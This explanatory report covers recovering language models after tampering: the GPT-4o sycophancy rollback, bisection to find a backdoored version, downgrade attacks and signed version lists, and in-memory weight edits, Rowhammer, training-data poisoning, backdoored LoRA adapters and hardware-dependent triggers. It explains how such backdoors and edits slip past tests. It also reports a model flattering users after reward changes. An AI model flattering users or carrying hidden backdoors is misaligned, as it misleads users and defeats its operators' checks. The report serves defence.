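Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback, and blamed the model's flattery on a change in its wording. OpenAI attributed the flattery to the model's training, which nobody outside the company could examine.

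### Why the tests missed the fault

During this kind of training, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the training program makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

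OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Their approval was weak evidence, since user approval had also helped push the model towards flattery. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

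OpenAI already had a standard to test against. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company's published rules for its models include a section against sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

### Seven steps of a rollback

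OpenAI has not published its internal procedure. After suspected tampering, a careful operator would go through these steps:

1. **Freeze changes.** Staff stop automatic releases, which could overwrite the restored model, and clean-up jobs, which could delete the copy they need.
2. **Preserve the suspect version.** They copy its files and logs to isolated storage. They also take one affected server out of service without restarting it, because a restart would erase the weights in its memory, and these may differ from the files.
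3. **Choose the target.** This should be the newest version that they can show is older than the tampering. Tabassam (2023), in *MLOps*, describes automated systems that keep a pointer to each earlier model along with its test results, which makes the choice quicker.
4. **Verify it.** They check its signature and hashes on a clean machine.
5. **Load it on part of the fleet.** Two servers out of 40 are enough to show whether the old model starts and answers test prompts properly.
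6. **Move traffic.** They send it perhaps 5 per cent of requests, then 25, then all of them, and pause if errors or delays increase.
7. **Check behaviour.** They repeat the test that revealed the problem on every server, and confirm that none still runs the suspect version.

OpenAI's third step was easy because the public had already used the previous version. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

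When a release is faulty, the operator can reasonably let it keep answering while the servers switch over. After tampering, a gradual switch gives more users altered answers, so the operator may do better to shut the service down or to serve fewer people from the few servers that are already clean.

### What has to match the old weights

Tabassam warns that mismatched software for preparing a model's input can cause many kinds of error. The table lists what could go wrong if an operator restored the weights but left everything else at the newer version.

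| Part left at the newer version | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer | The server gives some pieces of text different numbers from the ones the old weights learned |
| Chat template | The prompt contains control tokens that the old weights never saw in training |
| Serving code | The program can't load the old format, or handles it incorrectly |
| Adapters | The server adds adjustments calculated for different weights |
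| Caches | The server reuses results that the withdrawn model produced |

Adapters and caches are easy to forget because they are usually stored outside the model's folder. An adapter fits any version with the same dimensions, so the server may load the wrong one without an error and give worse answers. Operators can prevent this by recording the base model's digest with each adapter.

Many servers cache their intermediate results for text that begins many prompts, such as a long system prompt, to avoid reprocessing it. After a rollback, a server might combine cached results from the withdrawn model with new calculations by the restored one, producing an answer that comes from neither model alone. Restarting the server clears a cache in its memory but not one on a shared disk. Some applications also save finished answers and could keep showing users the withdrawn model's output for days.

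A rollback also has to account for the system prompt. OpenAI wrote Sunday's instructions for a model that flattered too much, and the earlier version might not have needed them. OpenAI has not said whether it removed them. Restoring the weights also doesn't erase what a chat service has remembered about its users. OpenAI had seen cases in which this memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

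### Spare capacity and downtime

Suppose a service has 40 servers and needs 36 of them at its busiest. Each takes an hour to load the model, the time vLLM allows for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The operator can take only four servers out of use at once, so the rollback needs ten rounds:

(40 / 4) × 1 hour = 10 hours

| Approach | Servers loading at once | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at the busiest time | 4 | 10 hours |
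| Switch at night, when 20 servers are enough | 20 | 2 hours |
| Rent 36 more servers and load them first | 36 | 1 hour |
| Shut the service down | 40 | 1 hour, with no answers during it |

These times exclude downloading and checking the files. Renting a second set of servers is fast and keeps the service running, but a company may not find 36 suitable machines at short notice. If a server has enough memory for both models, it can keep the old one loaded and switch to it within seconds. But the second model takes up memory that users' conversations would otherwise use, so the server can handle fewer requests.

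OpenAI has not disclosed how many servers it had to switch. The switch took 24 hours, compared with 57 minutes for Prime Intellect, but OpenAI was running a far larger service and chose to move cautiously.

### Finding the last good version by halving

OpenAI knew which update had caused the problem, but an operator who discovers a backdoor may have dozens of stored versions and not know which one first contained it. If someone altered the model before the company signed it, the hashes and signatures will all match, and the operator has to test how the versions behave.

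Programmers can quickly find the version that introduced a fault by using bisection, which Git includes as a command. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) describes the method formally. The search starts with a version known to be good and a later one known to be bad, then tests the version halfway between them. If that version is good, the fault came later, and if it is bad, the fault was already there. Each test rules out half of the remaining candidates.

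Suppose version 0 is good, version 64 is bad, and the backdoor first appeared in version 41. There are 64 candidates for the first bad version, and six tests find the right one, because 2⁶ = 64:

| Test | Version tested | Result | First bad version must be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Good | 33–64 |
| 2 | 48 | Bad | 33–48 |
| 3 | 40 | Good | 41–48 |
| 4 | 44 | Bad | 41–44 |
| 5 | 42 | Bad | 41–42 |
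| 6 | 41 | Bad | 41 |

The operator can restore version 40. If loading and testing a version takes an hour, the search takes six hours instead of the 64 needed to test every version. With three servers, the operator can test versions 16, 32 and 48 at the same time and cut the candidates to a quarter in each round, so the search takes three hours.

Starting the search near the newest changes can be faster still. Gao and colleagues studied 8,172 bug reports from three large software projects and found that half of the bugs came from the newest 0.69 per cent of changes. Their program uses each project's past bugs to estimate where a new one is likely to be, then divides the versions at the point where the bug is equally likely to be on either side, instead of at the midpoint. It needed about 26 per cent fewer tests on average.

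Suppose the operator thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the backdoor arrived in the last eight of the 64 versions. Testing version 56 first then reduces the average number of tests to below five. But the study's figures cover only programmers' mistakes that were noticed and reported. A hidden backdoor could be much older, so evidence of when an intruder had access is a better guide.

### When the search gives the wrong answer

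Halving is reliable only if the fault stays in every version after it first appears and the test always detects it. Wang and Hong (2025) point out in *Time Travel* that one wrong test result invalidates the whole search.

In the example, suppose the second test fails to trigger the backdoor, so version 48 appears to be good. The search moves on to versions 49–64, and tests of versions 56, 52, 50 and 49 all correctly find the backdoor. The operator concludes that version 49 was the first bad one and restores version 48, which contains the backdoor.

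If the test misses the backdoor 10 per cent of the time, the chance of testing the four bad versions in the table without a miss is only 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Running every test three times would raise this to 99.6 per cent, but the operator can use fewer runs by repeating the test only on the version the search selects. This works because, whenever a miss leads the search to a bad version, the test has missed the backdoor in that version. If the runs are independent, three more would all miss the backdoor only once in 1,000 times. If one of them finds it, the search has to resume among the earlier versions.

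Repeating a test doesn't help if it can never detect the fault. OpenAI's tests before the release did not measure sycophancy, so a search that relied on them could have passed the faulty version every time.

The opposite mistake, a false alarm, does less harm. If the test wrongly reports a backdoor in version 32, the search ends at version 31. That version is intact, but the company loses nine versions of legitimate work.

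Faults can also disappear and return. Suppose an intruder altered versions 20 to 30, restored the original to avoid discovery, and altered the model again from version 51. The search would test version 32, which is good, and then skip all earlier versions. It would correctly report that version 50 is good and 51 is bad, but the operator wouldn't learn that users had also received altered answers from versions 20 to 30. Git's guide to bisection notes that a history can contain more than one "first bad commit".

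Even with this method, the operator also has to check the hashes of all 64 stored copies, because an intruder inside the archive can alter any of them. At the speed Dhekne measured, checking 64 copies of a 140-gigabyte model would take one computer almost eight hours.

### Downgrade attacks

An intruder can also misuse old versions. Suppose a company learns that a certain phrase makes model A ignore its safety instructions, and replaces model A with model B. Model A's signature is still valid, so an intruder who can write to a server's disk can put model A back and use the phrase.

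An intruder who makes a server return to an older model is carrying out a downgrade attack. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a rollback attack, which is confusing here because an operator's own rollback has the same effect on the files. A server has to be able to tell whether the company or an intruder is restoring the old model.

One defence is a list of withdrawn versions that the server checks before loading a model. The hashes of 100 versions take up only about three kilobytes. But an intruder can give the server an older copy of the list, from before the company withdrew model A. The list also omits old versions with flaws that only the attacker knows about. A list of the versions that servers may load is safer.

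### Version numbers and expiry dates

The Update Framework is an open specification for protecting software updates, begun in 2009. It does not depend on what the files contain, so an operator could use it for models. Instead of signing the files themselves, the publisher signs four small lists:

| List | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Root | The keys that may sign each list |
| Targets | The size and hash of every approved file |
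| Snapshot | The version number of the current targets list |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot list |

Every list has its own version number and expiry date. When a server looks for an update, it checks that enough of the right keys have signed each list, that the list's version number is not lower than the last one the server accepted, and that the list has not expired. The server then downloads the file and compares its hash with the one in the targets list. If the file isn't on that list, the server refuses it.

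Suppose targets list 11 approves model A and list 12 approves model B. A server that has accepted list 12 will reject list 11, so an intruder can't use the older list to bring back model A. The server has to make this check every time it loads a model, not only when it downloads an update.

Expiry dates limit a different attack, the freeze attack, in which an intruder keeps showing the server a list it has already seen and hides the newer one. If the timestamp list expires after a day, the intruder can hide the withdrawal of a model for at most a day. Expiry also protects a new server, which has no earlier version number to compare against. But if the signing service is down for longer than a day, servers can no longer confirm which model to load. Servers also need correct clocks, since an intruder who sets a clock back can make an expired list look valid.

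In a fast-forward attack, an intruder with stolen keys signs a list with an enormous version number, such as 1,000,000, so that servers reject the publisher's real list 13 as too old. To recover, the publisher replaces the stolen keys. When a server detects that the timestamp or snapshot keys have changed, it deletes its saved copies of both lists and accepts the publisher's numbering again.

A programming mistake can disable all of this without any visible sign. Enginsight, a database of security flaws, describes one in go-tuf, a program that implements the specification. For most new lists, go-tuf compared the list's number with zero instead of the last number it had accepted, so those lists always passed. Operators should give a test server an old list and confirm that the server rejects it.

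### Counters that an administrator cannot reset

An ordinary server saves the last accepted version number on its disk, where an intruder with administrator rights can change it. Many servers have a security chip, called a Trusted Platform Module, that can protect the number better with a counter that only goes up.

*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses such a chip for a related problem. The system trains small decision-tree models on sensitive data, such as medical records, in a protected area of the processor. Each round of training can reveal a little about the people in the data, so the program has a privacy budget and stops when the budget is used up. Between rounds, the program encrypts its state and saves it to disk. A dishonest administrator can't edit the saved state but could replace it with an older one, in which the budget is not yet used up.

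To prevent this, the program stores a hash chain in the chip instead of a simple count. Each new value depends on the previous value and the latest data:

new value = hash(previous value, new data)

The encrypted state on the disk contains the same value. At the start of each round, the program compares the two and stops if they differ. It then calculates the next value, writes it to the chip, trains the model and saves the new state. An older state contains an older value, so the program rejects it.

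The chain also allows recovery from a crash. If the machine fails during training, the value on the chip is one step ahead of the value on the disk. The program hashes the value on the disk together with the data it was using, and continues only if the result matches the value on the chip. It can therefore repeat the interrupted round, but only with the same data.

By updating the chip before it trains, the program prevents an attack that was possible on an earlier system, ElephantDP, which updated its counter afterwards. An attacker could stop ElephantDP just before the update and run the same calculation repeatedly, learning something about the data each time from how long it took.

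The protection added about five seconds to each round of training, mostly for secure communication with the chip. That delay would hardly matter to a server that takes an hour to load a language model. But Kirschte and colleagues designed the system to protect a privacy budget, and their argument for its security is informal. To use the idea for model releases, an operator would have to adapt it, perhaps by adding each signed list to the chain in place of training data.

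The chip also can't help if an intruder replaces the program that checks it, unless something else, such as attestation, detects the replacement. An intruder who can't forge the value may still be able to overwrite it, and then the program won't run. So the operator needs a way to set up the chip again, with approval from more than one person.

### Bringing back a model that servers refuse

These defences can block a legitimate recovery. Suppose the company signs list 12, then discovers that someone had already tampered with model B. It needs to restore model A, but its servers reject list 11, just as they would if an intruder had supplied it. Turning off the check during the emergency would let the company restore model A, but it would also let an intruder restore anything the company had ever signed.

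The company can instead issue the old model under a new number. In The Update Framework, version numbers belong to the lists and not to the files, so the release team can sign a list 13 that contains model A's hash:

| Signed list | Model it approves | Response of a server that has accepted list 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | A | Refuses it, because 11 is lower than 12 |
| 12 | B | Keeps using it |
| 13 | A | Accepts it |

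Model A's files don't change and only the small lists are new, so nobody has to upload or encrypt 140 gigabytes again. An intruder without the signing keys can't create list 13, and once the servers have accepted list 13, they will reject list 12 and the altered model B.

Returning to an earlier model is harder if the version number is part of the model file. If an operator included the number in an encrypted model's authentication tags to prevent replay, they would have to compute new tags, which in practice means encrypting the files again. Putting the number in a separate signed list avoids this problem.

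The company still has to deal with the flaw that made it withdraw model A. It could filter out the dangerous phrase before it reaches the model, or restore a version from before the flaw appeared. It should also set an early expiry date on list 13, so that someone has to decide whether to keep using model A.

Signing the list may be the slowest part, because The Update Framework recommends keeping all the main keys offline except the timestamp key, and the company may require two or three people to sign. If the company signed list 13 in advance and stored it for emergencies, the list would need the same protection as the keys, because anyone who stole it could use it to force the servers back to model A. Practising the signing procedure is safer and shows how long it takes to gather enough keyholders at a weekend.

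## Tampering that checks on stored files miss

A hash or signature check on a stored file can't detect changes made to the weights after a server loads them into memory. It also can't detect a backdoor that entered the model during training, because the reference hash was computed from a model that already had the backdoor.

### Attacks through hardware and firmware

In October 2026 Eclypsium, which sells protection for hardware and firmware (the software built into a device), published two demonstrations of attacks on a model's weights. The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes both. In one, the researchers altered the weights remotely, which raised the model's estimate of the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says such an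 attack can take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium as explaining that "a sufficiently privileged component" can change the weights after the normal checks have finished. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) lists components that could do this, including firmware, memory controllers and the processors that manage a server. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. The demonstrations therefore show what an intruder could do after gaining deep access to a server, but are weak evidence of how easily someone could gain that access.

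Geller also quotes a less obvious example from Eclypsium, in which a change makes a coding model slightly more likely to choose an unsafe software package. A user might notice bad advice about chest pain, but these unsafe choices could look like ordinary mistakes.

According to Garland's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration. NVIDIA's spokesperson nevertheless played down the result, telling reporters that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them. That may be correct, but the protection helps only operators who have it and have switched it on. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, though 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings.

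### Editing one subject in memory

An attacker who can get malicious code into the program that runs a model may not need to touch the hardware. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, demonstrated this with a small language model that had learned a handful of questions and answers. They work for Stealthium, which sells monitoring software for graphics processors. They ran the same command with the same question twice. Before the second run, a malicious software library edited the weights in the graphics processor's memory. The second answer meant the opposite of the first, although the model's file on disk had not changed.

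The library used a method called rank-one model editing, which Meng and others introduced in 2022. One layer of a language model multiplies a matrix of weights, W, by a list of numbers, k, that represents the text so far. The edit adds a second matrix, built from two lists of numbers, u and v. The layer's output then becomes:

Wk + u(v · k)

The number v · k measures how closely the text matches the pattern v. If v matches the pattern for one subject, such as the Moon landing, v · k is large for questions about that subject and close to zero for most others. The model's other answers barely change, so a general test of its abilities would probably not reveal the edit.

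Attackers could realistically tamper with a model through a malicious library. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite an attack in April 2026 in which two versions of lightning, a Python package for training models, began stealing passwords and keys as soon as a program imported them. A similar attack in March affected LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models. Both attacks stole credentials and did not edit weights, but a library that can steal credentials can usually edit weights too. If a team builds an infected package into its container image and signs the image, the signatures on the image and the model will both be valid.

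Stealthium's software traces each calculation on the graphics processor back to the Python code that requested it. The company describes its method for detecting the weight changes themselves as ongoing research. The test is good evidence that the attack leaves the stored file intact, but weaker evidence that the product works, because the company tested its own software on a tiny model and not on a busy server, where false alarms are more likely.

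### Memory errors caused by another user

Computer memory stores bits as small electrical charges in rows of cells. A program that rapidly accesses some rows can disturb the charges in adjacent rows and flip bits there. This technique is called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, first showed it on NVIDIA graphics processors. The attacker could be another customer whose program shares the processor but has no permission to read or write the victim's weights.

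The researchers used an A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack* reports that they produced eight bit flips across four sections of its memory. SecurityBrief Asia names five image-recognition networks that were vulnerable, and reports that a single flip cut accuracy on the ImageNet test from 80% to as little as 0.1%. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so 0.1% is no better than guessing.

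One bit can do so much damage because some bits affect a number's value far more than others. In the 16-bit format from the encryption example, flipping the second bit of 0.5, an exponent bit, changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A number that large can overwhelm every other value in the calculation.

This kind of sabotage is easy to notice because the model stops working, and reloading the file repairs it. Planting a subtle backdoor would be much harder with only eight flips in places the attacker can't freely choose.

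NVIDIA responded in 2025 by urging customers to turn on error-correcting codes (The Hacker News, 2025), which store extra bits with each block of memory. The common kind can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three flips can look like a single flip of a different bit. In *GPUThor*, Lin and Qu (2026) produced 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics processors, including double and triple flips that error correction could not repair. They report that this makes it practical to crash a protected processor or gain higher privileges on the machine. An attacker with those privileges could edit the weights deliberately instead of relying on lucky flips.

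Lin and Qu tested four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The data-centre processors that run the largest models mostly use a different type of memory, so the results may not apply to them. Error correction is still worth having because it stops the weaker attacks and can report errors that deserve investigation. An operator can also avoid sharing a processor with strangers.

### Why reloading may not be enough

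Reloading a verified file overwrites the altered weights in memory, but whatever altered them can alter them again if it is still on the machine.

| What the intruder changed | After reloading the verified model | What removes the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weights in memory | The model is correct | Nothing more, if the intruder has lost access |
| A library in the server program | The library can edit the weights again | A clean container image |
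| The operating system or a driver | The intruder can edit the weights again | Reinstalling the machine from a trusted image |
| The server's firmware | The intruder can return even after a reinstallation | Rewriting the firmware from outside, or replacing the hardware |

The last row matters because many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. In 2019, Eclypsium described attacks in which malicious code stayed in this controller after a rented server passed from one customer to the next. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in such firmware and nine working attacks.

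Rebuilding servers from clean images, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, would not remove malicious code from a management controller. An operator who suspects firmware tampering should restore the model on different machines and set the old ones aside. A company that rents its servers usually can't inspect the controller, so it has to ask the provider for other hardware and for evidence that the provider checks its firmware.

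### What rechecking weights in memory costs

An operator can hash the weights in memory at intervals and compare each hash with a reference. With Gan and Ghodsi's method, a graphics processor might hash a 140-gigabyte model in about eight seconds, if their results hold for models that large. The table assumes that the server stops answering requests during each check and that the intruder's change is permanent.

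| Time between checks | Processor time used | Average delay before a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 13% | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 1.3% | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 30 minutes |

Checking a model split over eight processors would take about an eighth of the time. On an ordinary main processor, the same check would take seven minutes or more, plus the time to copy the weights out of the graphics processor.

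Checking a random sample of the weights takes less processor time than checking all of them. If the operator divided the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and checked a random 1 per cent of them every minute, the checks would use about 0.13 per cent of the processor's time. A rank-one edit to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights can affect all 4,096 of the blocks that hold it, so the first sample would almost certainly include one of them. A single flipped bit affects only one block, and each sample has a 1 per cent chance of including that block. The operator would need 69 samples, which would take more than an hour, for an even chance of finding it.

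Server programs often rearrange or round the weights as they load them, so the contents of memory do not match the file's hash. The operator therefore has to load a verified model on a clean machine and record reference hashes of the weights in memory. For the 17 million blocks of a 140-gigabyte model, the hashes take up about 550 megabytes.

An intruder can also change the weights for a single request and then restore them. If the altered weights are in memory for one minute in every ten, a check at a random moment has a 10 per cent chance of finding them. An intruder who controls the host can fake the check by returning the expected hashes. Rechecking is most useful against memory errors and malicious code that isn't designed to evade the check. Confidential computing offers more protection against an intruder with full control of the host, because it is designed to keep the host from writing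 to the model's memory. It would not have stopped Stealthium's malicious library, which ran inside the model's program, unless attestation had rejected that program at start-up.

### Poison in the training data

An attacker poisons a model by publishing documents where a developer is likely to collect training data, and the model learns the backdoor along with everything else.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make large models hard to poison, because their datasets are so large. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens,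 adding a fixed number of poisoned documents to each dataset.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model saw far more clean text than the smallest. If each document has 1,000 tokens, 250 of them make up about one millionth of the largest dataset. If the attack required even 0.1 per cent of that dataset, an attacker would have to supply 260,000 such documents. One person could write 250 web pages, so an individual could attempt the attack.

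The researchers chose a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a rare trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. This made success easy to measure, because gibberish is plainly different from normal output, and let them test a model straight after its first stage of training.

The choice also limits the conclusions, because gibberish is simple to learn and a backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code might need more documents. Developers train chat models further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and the gibberish experiments do not show that a backdoor from the first stage would survive this. The largest model had about one fortieth as many parameters as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers also added their documents directly, so they did not have to get them past a developer's filters.

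Souly and colleagues also found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, so the effect is not limited to the first stage of training. Later work examines more harmful behaviour. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. Fine-tuning data may be the more practical target, because the datasets are small and teams often download them ready-made.

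### Backdoored adapters

The adapters that many teams use in place of full fine-tuning are usually of a type called LoRA, which stores a change to the weights as two thin matrices, A and B. The server adds their product to the original weights:

new weights = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, in which A and B are each 16 numbers wide, has 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. That is still plenty of room for a backdoor. A rank of one was enough for the edit in Stealthium's demonstration.

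*The Philosopher's Stone* describes a method that turns a harmless adapter into a malicious one by strengthening the link between a trigger and the attacker's chosen output. In two case studies, an AI agent with such an adapter could use malware to control a system or send targeted phishing messages. The adapter remained at least as useful as before, so good reviews and high test scores are poor evidence of safety. None of the three defences the researchers designed was entirely effective.

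*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a two-stage method for screening adapters before a company puts them into service. Using two stages generally makes sense because nearly all adapters are harmless, so even an accurate test will mostly flag harmless ones. At the error rates of Bulut's summary-reading method, for example, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about one in 27 of the flagged models would have one. A company could run a slower, more thorough test on the flagged models, but running it on every model would take too long.

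If the adapter is still a separate file, the operator can simply remove it, because the base model is unchanged. If someone has merged the adapter into the weights, the operator needs the version from before the merge.

### Backdoors that tests do not reveal

An operator can use binary search to find a clean version in the history only if they have a test that reveals the backdoor. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) shows one way such a test can fail. The security company trained a model that behaved normally on an NVIDIA A100 but ran a command on the user's computer when the same weights were loaded on a Mac.

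CertiK trained its model to be triggered by a difference in rounding, which is normally harmless. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders and round along the way, which can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

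A company that tested this model on its A100 servers and then installed it on employees' Macs would have approved a model with a working backdoor. Operators should therefore test a model on the same hardware and software that will run it, and repeat the tests if a rollback moves it to different machines, such as rented servers with another type of processor.

Disabling a backdoor without replacing the model would avoid the need for a clean version, but this isn't reliable yet. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to suppress the hidden behaviour of 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters by adding a fixed pattern to each model's internal activity while it ran. A pattern based on a published method for detecting backdoors worked no better than random ones. A pattern based on the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor normally doesn't know its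 trigger.

### When an earlier checkpoint is clean

Version history is most useful when it is known at which stage the model was poisoned. If a company fine-tuned a clean base model on a poisoned dataset in March, it can return to the base model from February, remove the poisoned documents from the dataset and repeat the fine-tuning. To do this, it must have kept versions of the dataset, training code and settings from March as well as the weights.

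An early checkpoint is less likely to help if the poison was in the main training data, because developers usually shuffle it. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint after each 1 per cent of training, and 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random. The chance that even the first checkpoint saw none of them is:

0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

By the tenth checkpoint, the model would have been trained on about 25 poisoned documents. That may be too few to create a working backdoor, but the checkpoint still isn't clean, and a model that has completed only a tenth of its training is of little use to customers. The developer has to remove the poisoned documents and train again, almost from the start.

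A stored copy of the training data makes that possible if someone knows the trigger. A text of 260 billion tokens takes up roughly a terabyte, which a computer reading 200 megabytes per second could search for a phrase in about an hour and a half. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can leave out suspicious sources but would have no sure way to confirm that the new model is clean. Retraining on unchanged data would probably reproduce the backdoor.

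### The cost of training again

Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study would therefore take about 2 × 10²² calculations. If a data-centre processor performs 400 trillion calculations a second in practice and rents for $2.50 an hour, the training would take about 14,000 processor-hours and cost about $35,000.

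A commercial model is far more expensive. The next table applies the same assumptions to a 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Recovery | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a stored version and load it on eight processors in an hour | 8 | $20 |
| Restore the base model and repeat fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | About 30 | About $75 |
| Resume the main training from a checkpoint at 60% | 1.75 million | $4.4 million |
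| Repeat the main training from the start | 4.4 million | $11 million |

These are rough estimates that leave out staff, failed runs and the further training that turns the result into a chat model. Repeating all the training would take about 18 days with 10,000 processors, compared with an hour to restore a file. The company would also have to test the new model from scratch, because its answers would differ from the old one's even if the training went perfectly.

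Storage is cheap by comparison. At the cloud price used earlier, storing a full checkpoint of this model costs about $174 a year. If the poison came from a source that the developer added 60 per cent of the way through training, a checkpoint from just before then would save about $6.5 million. Storing the training text, about 60 terabytes, would cost roughly $10,700 a year, and without it the developer might not be able to find the poisoned documents.
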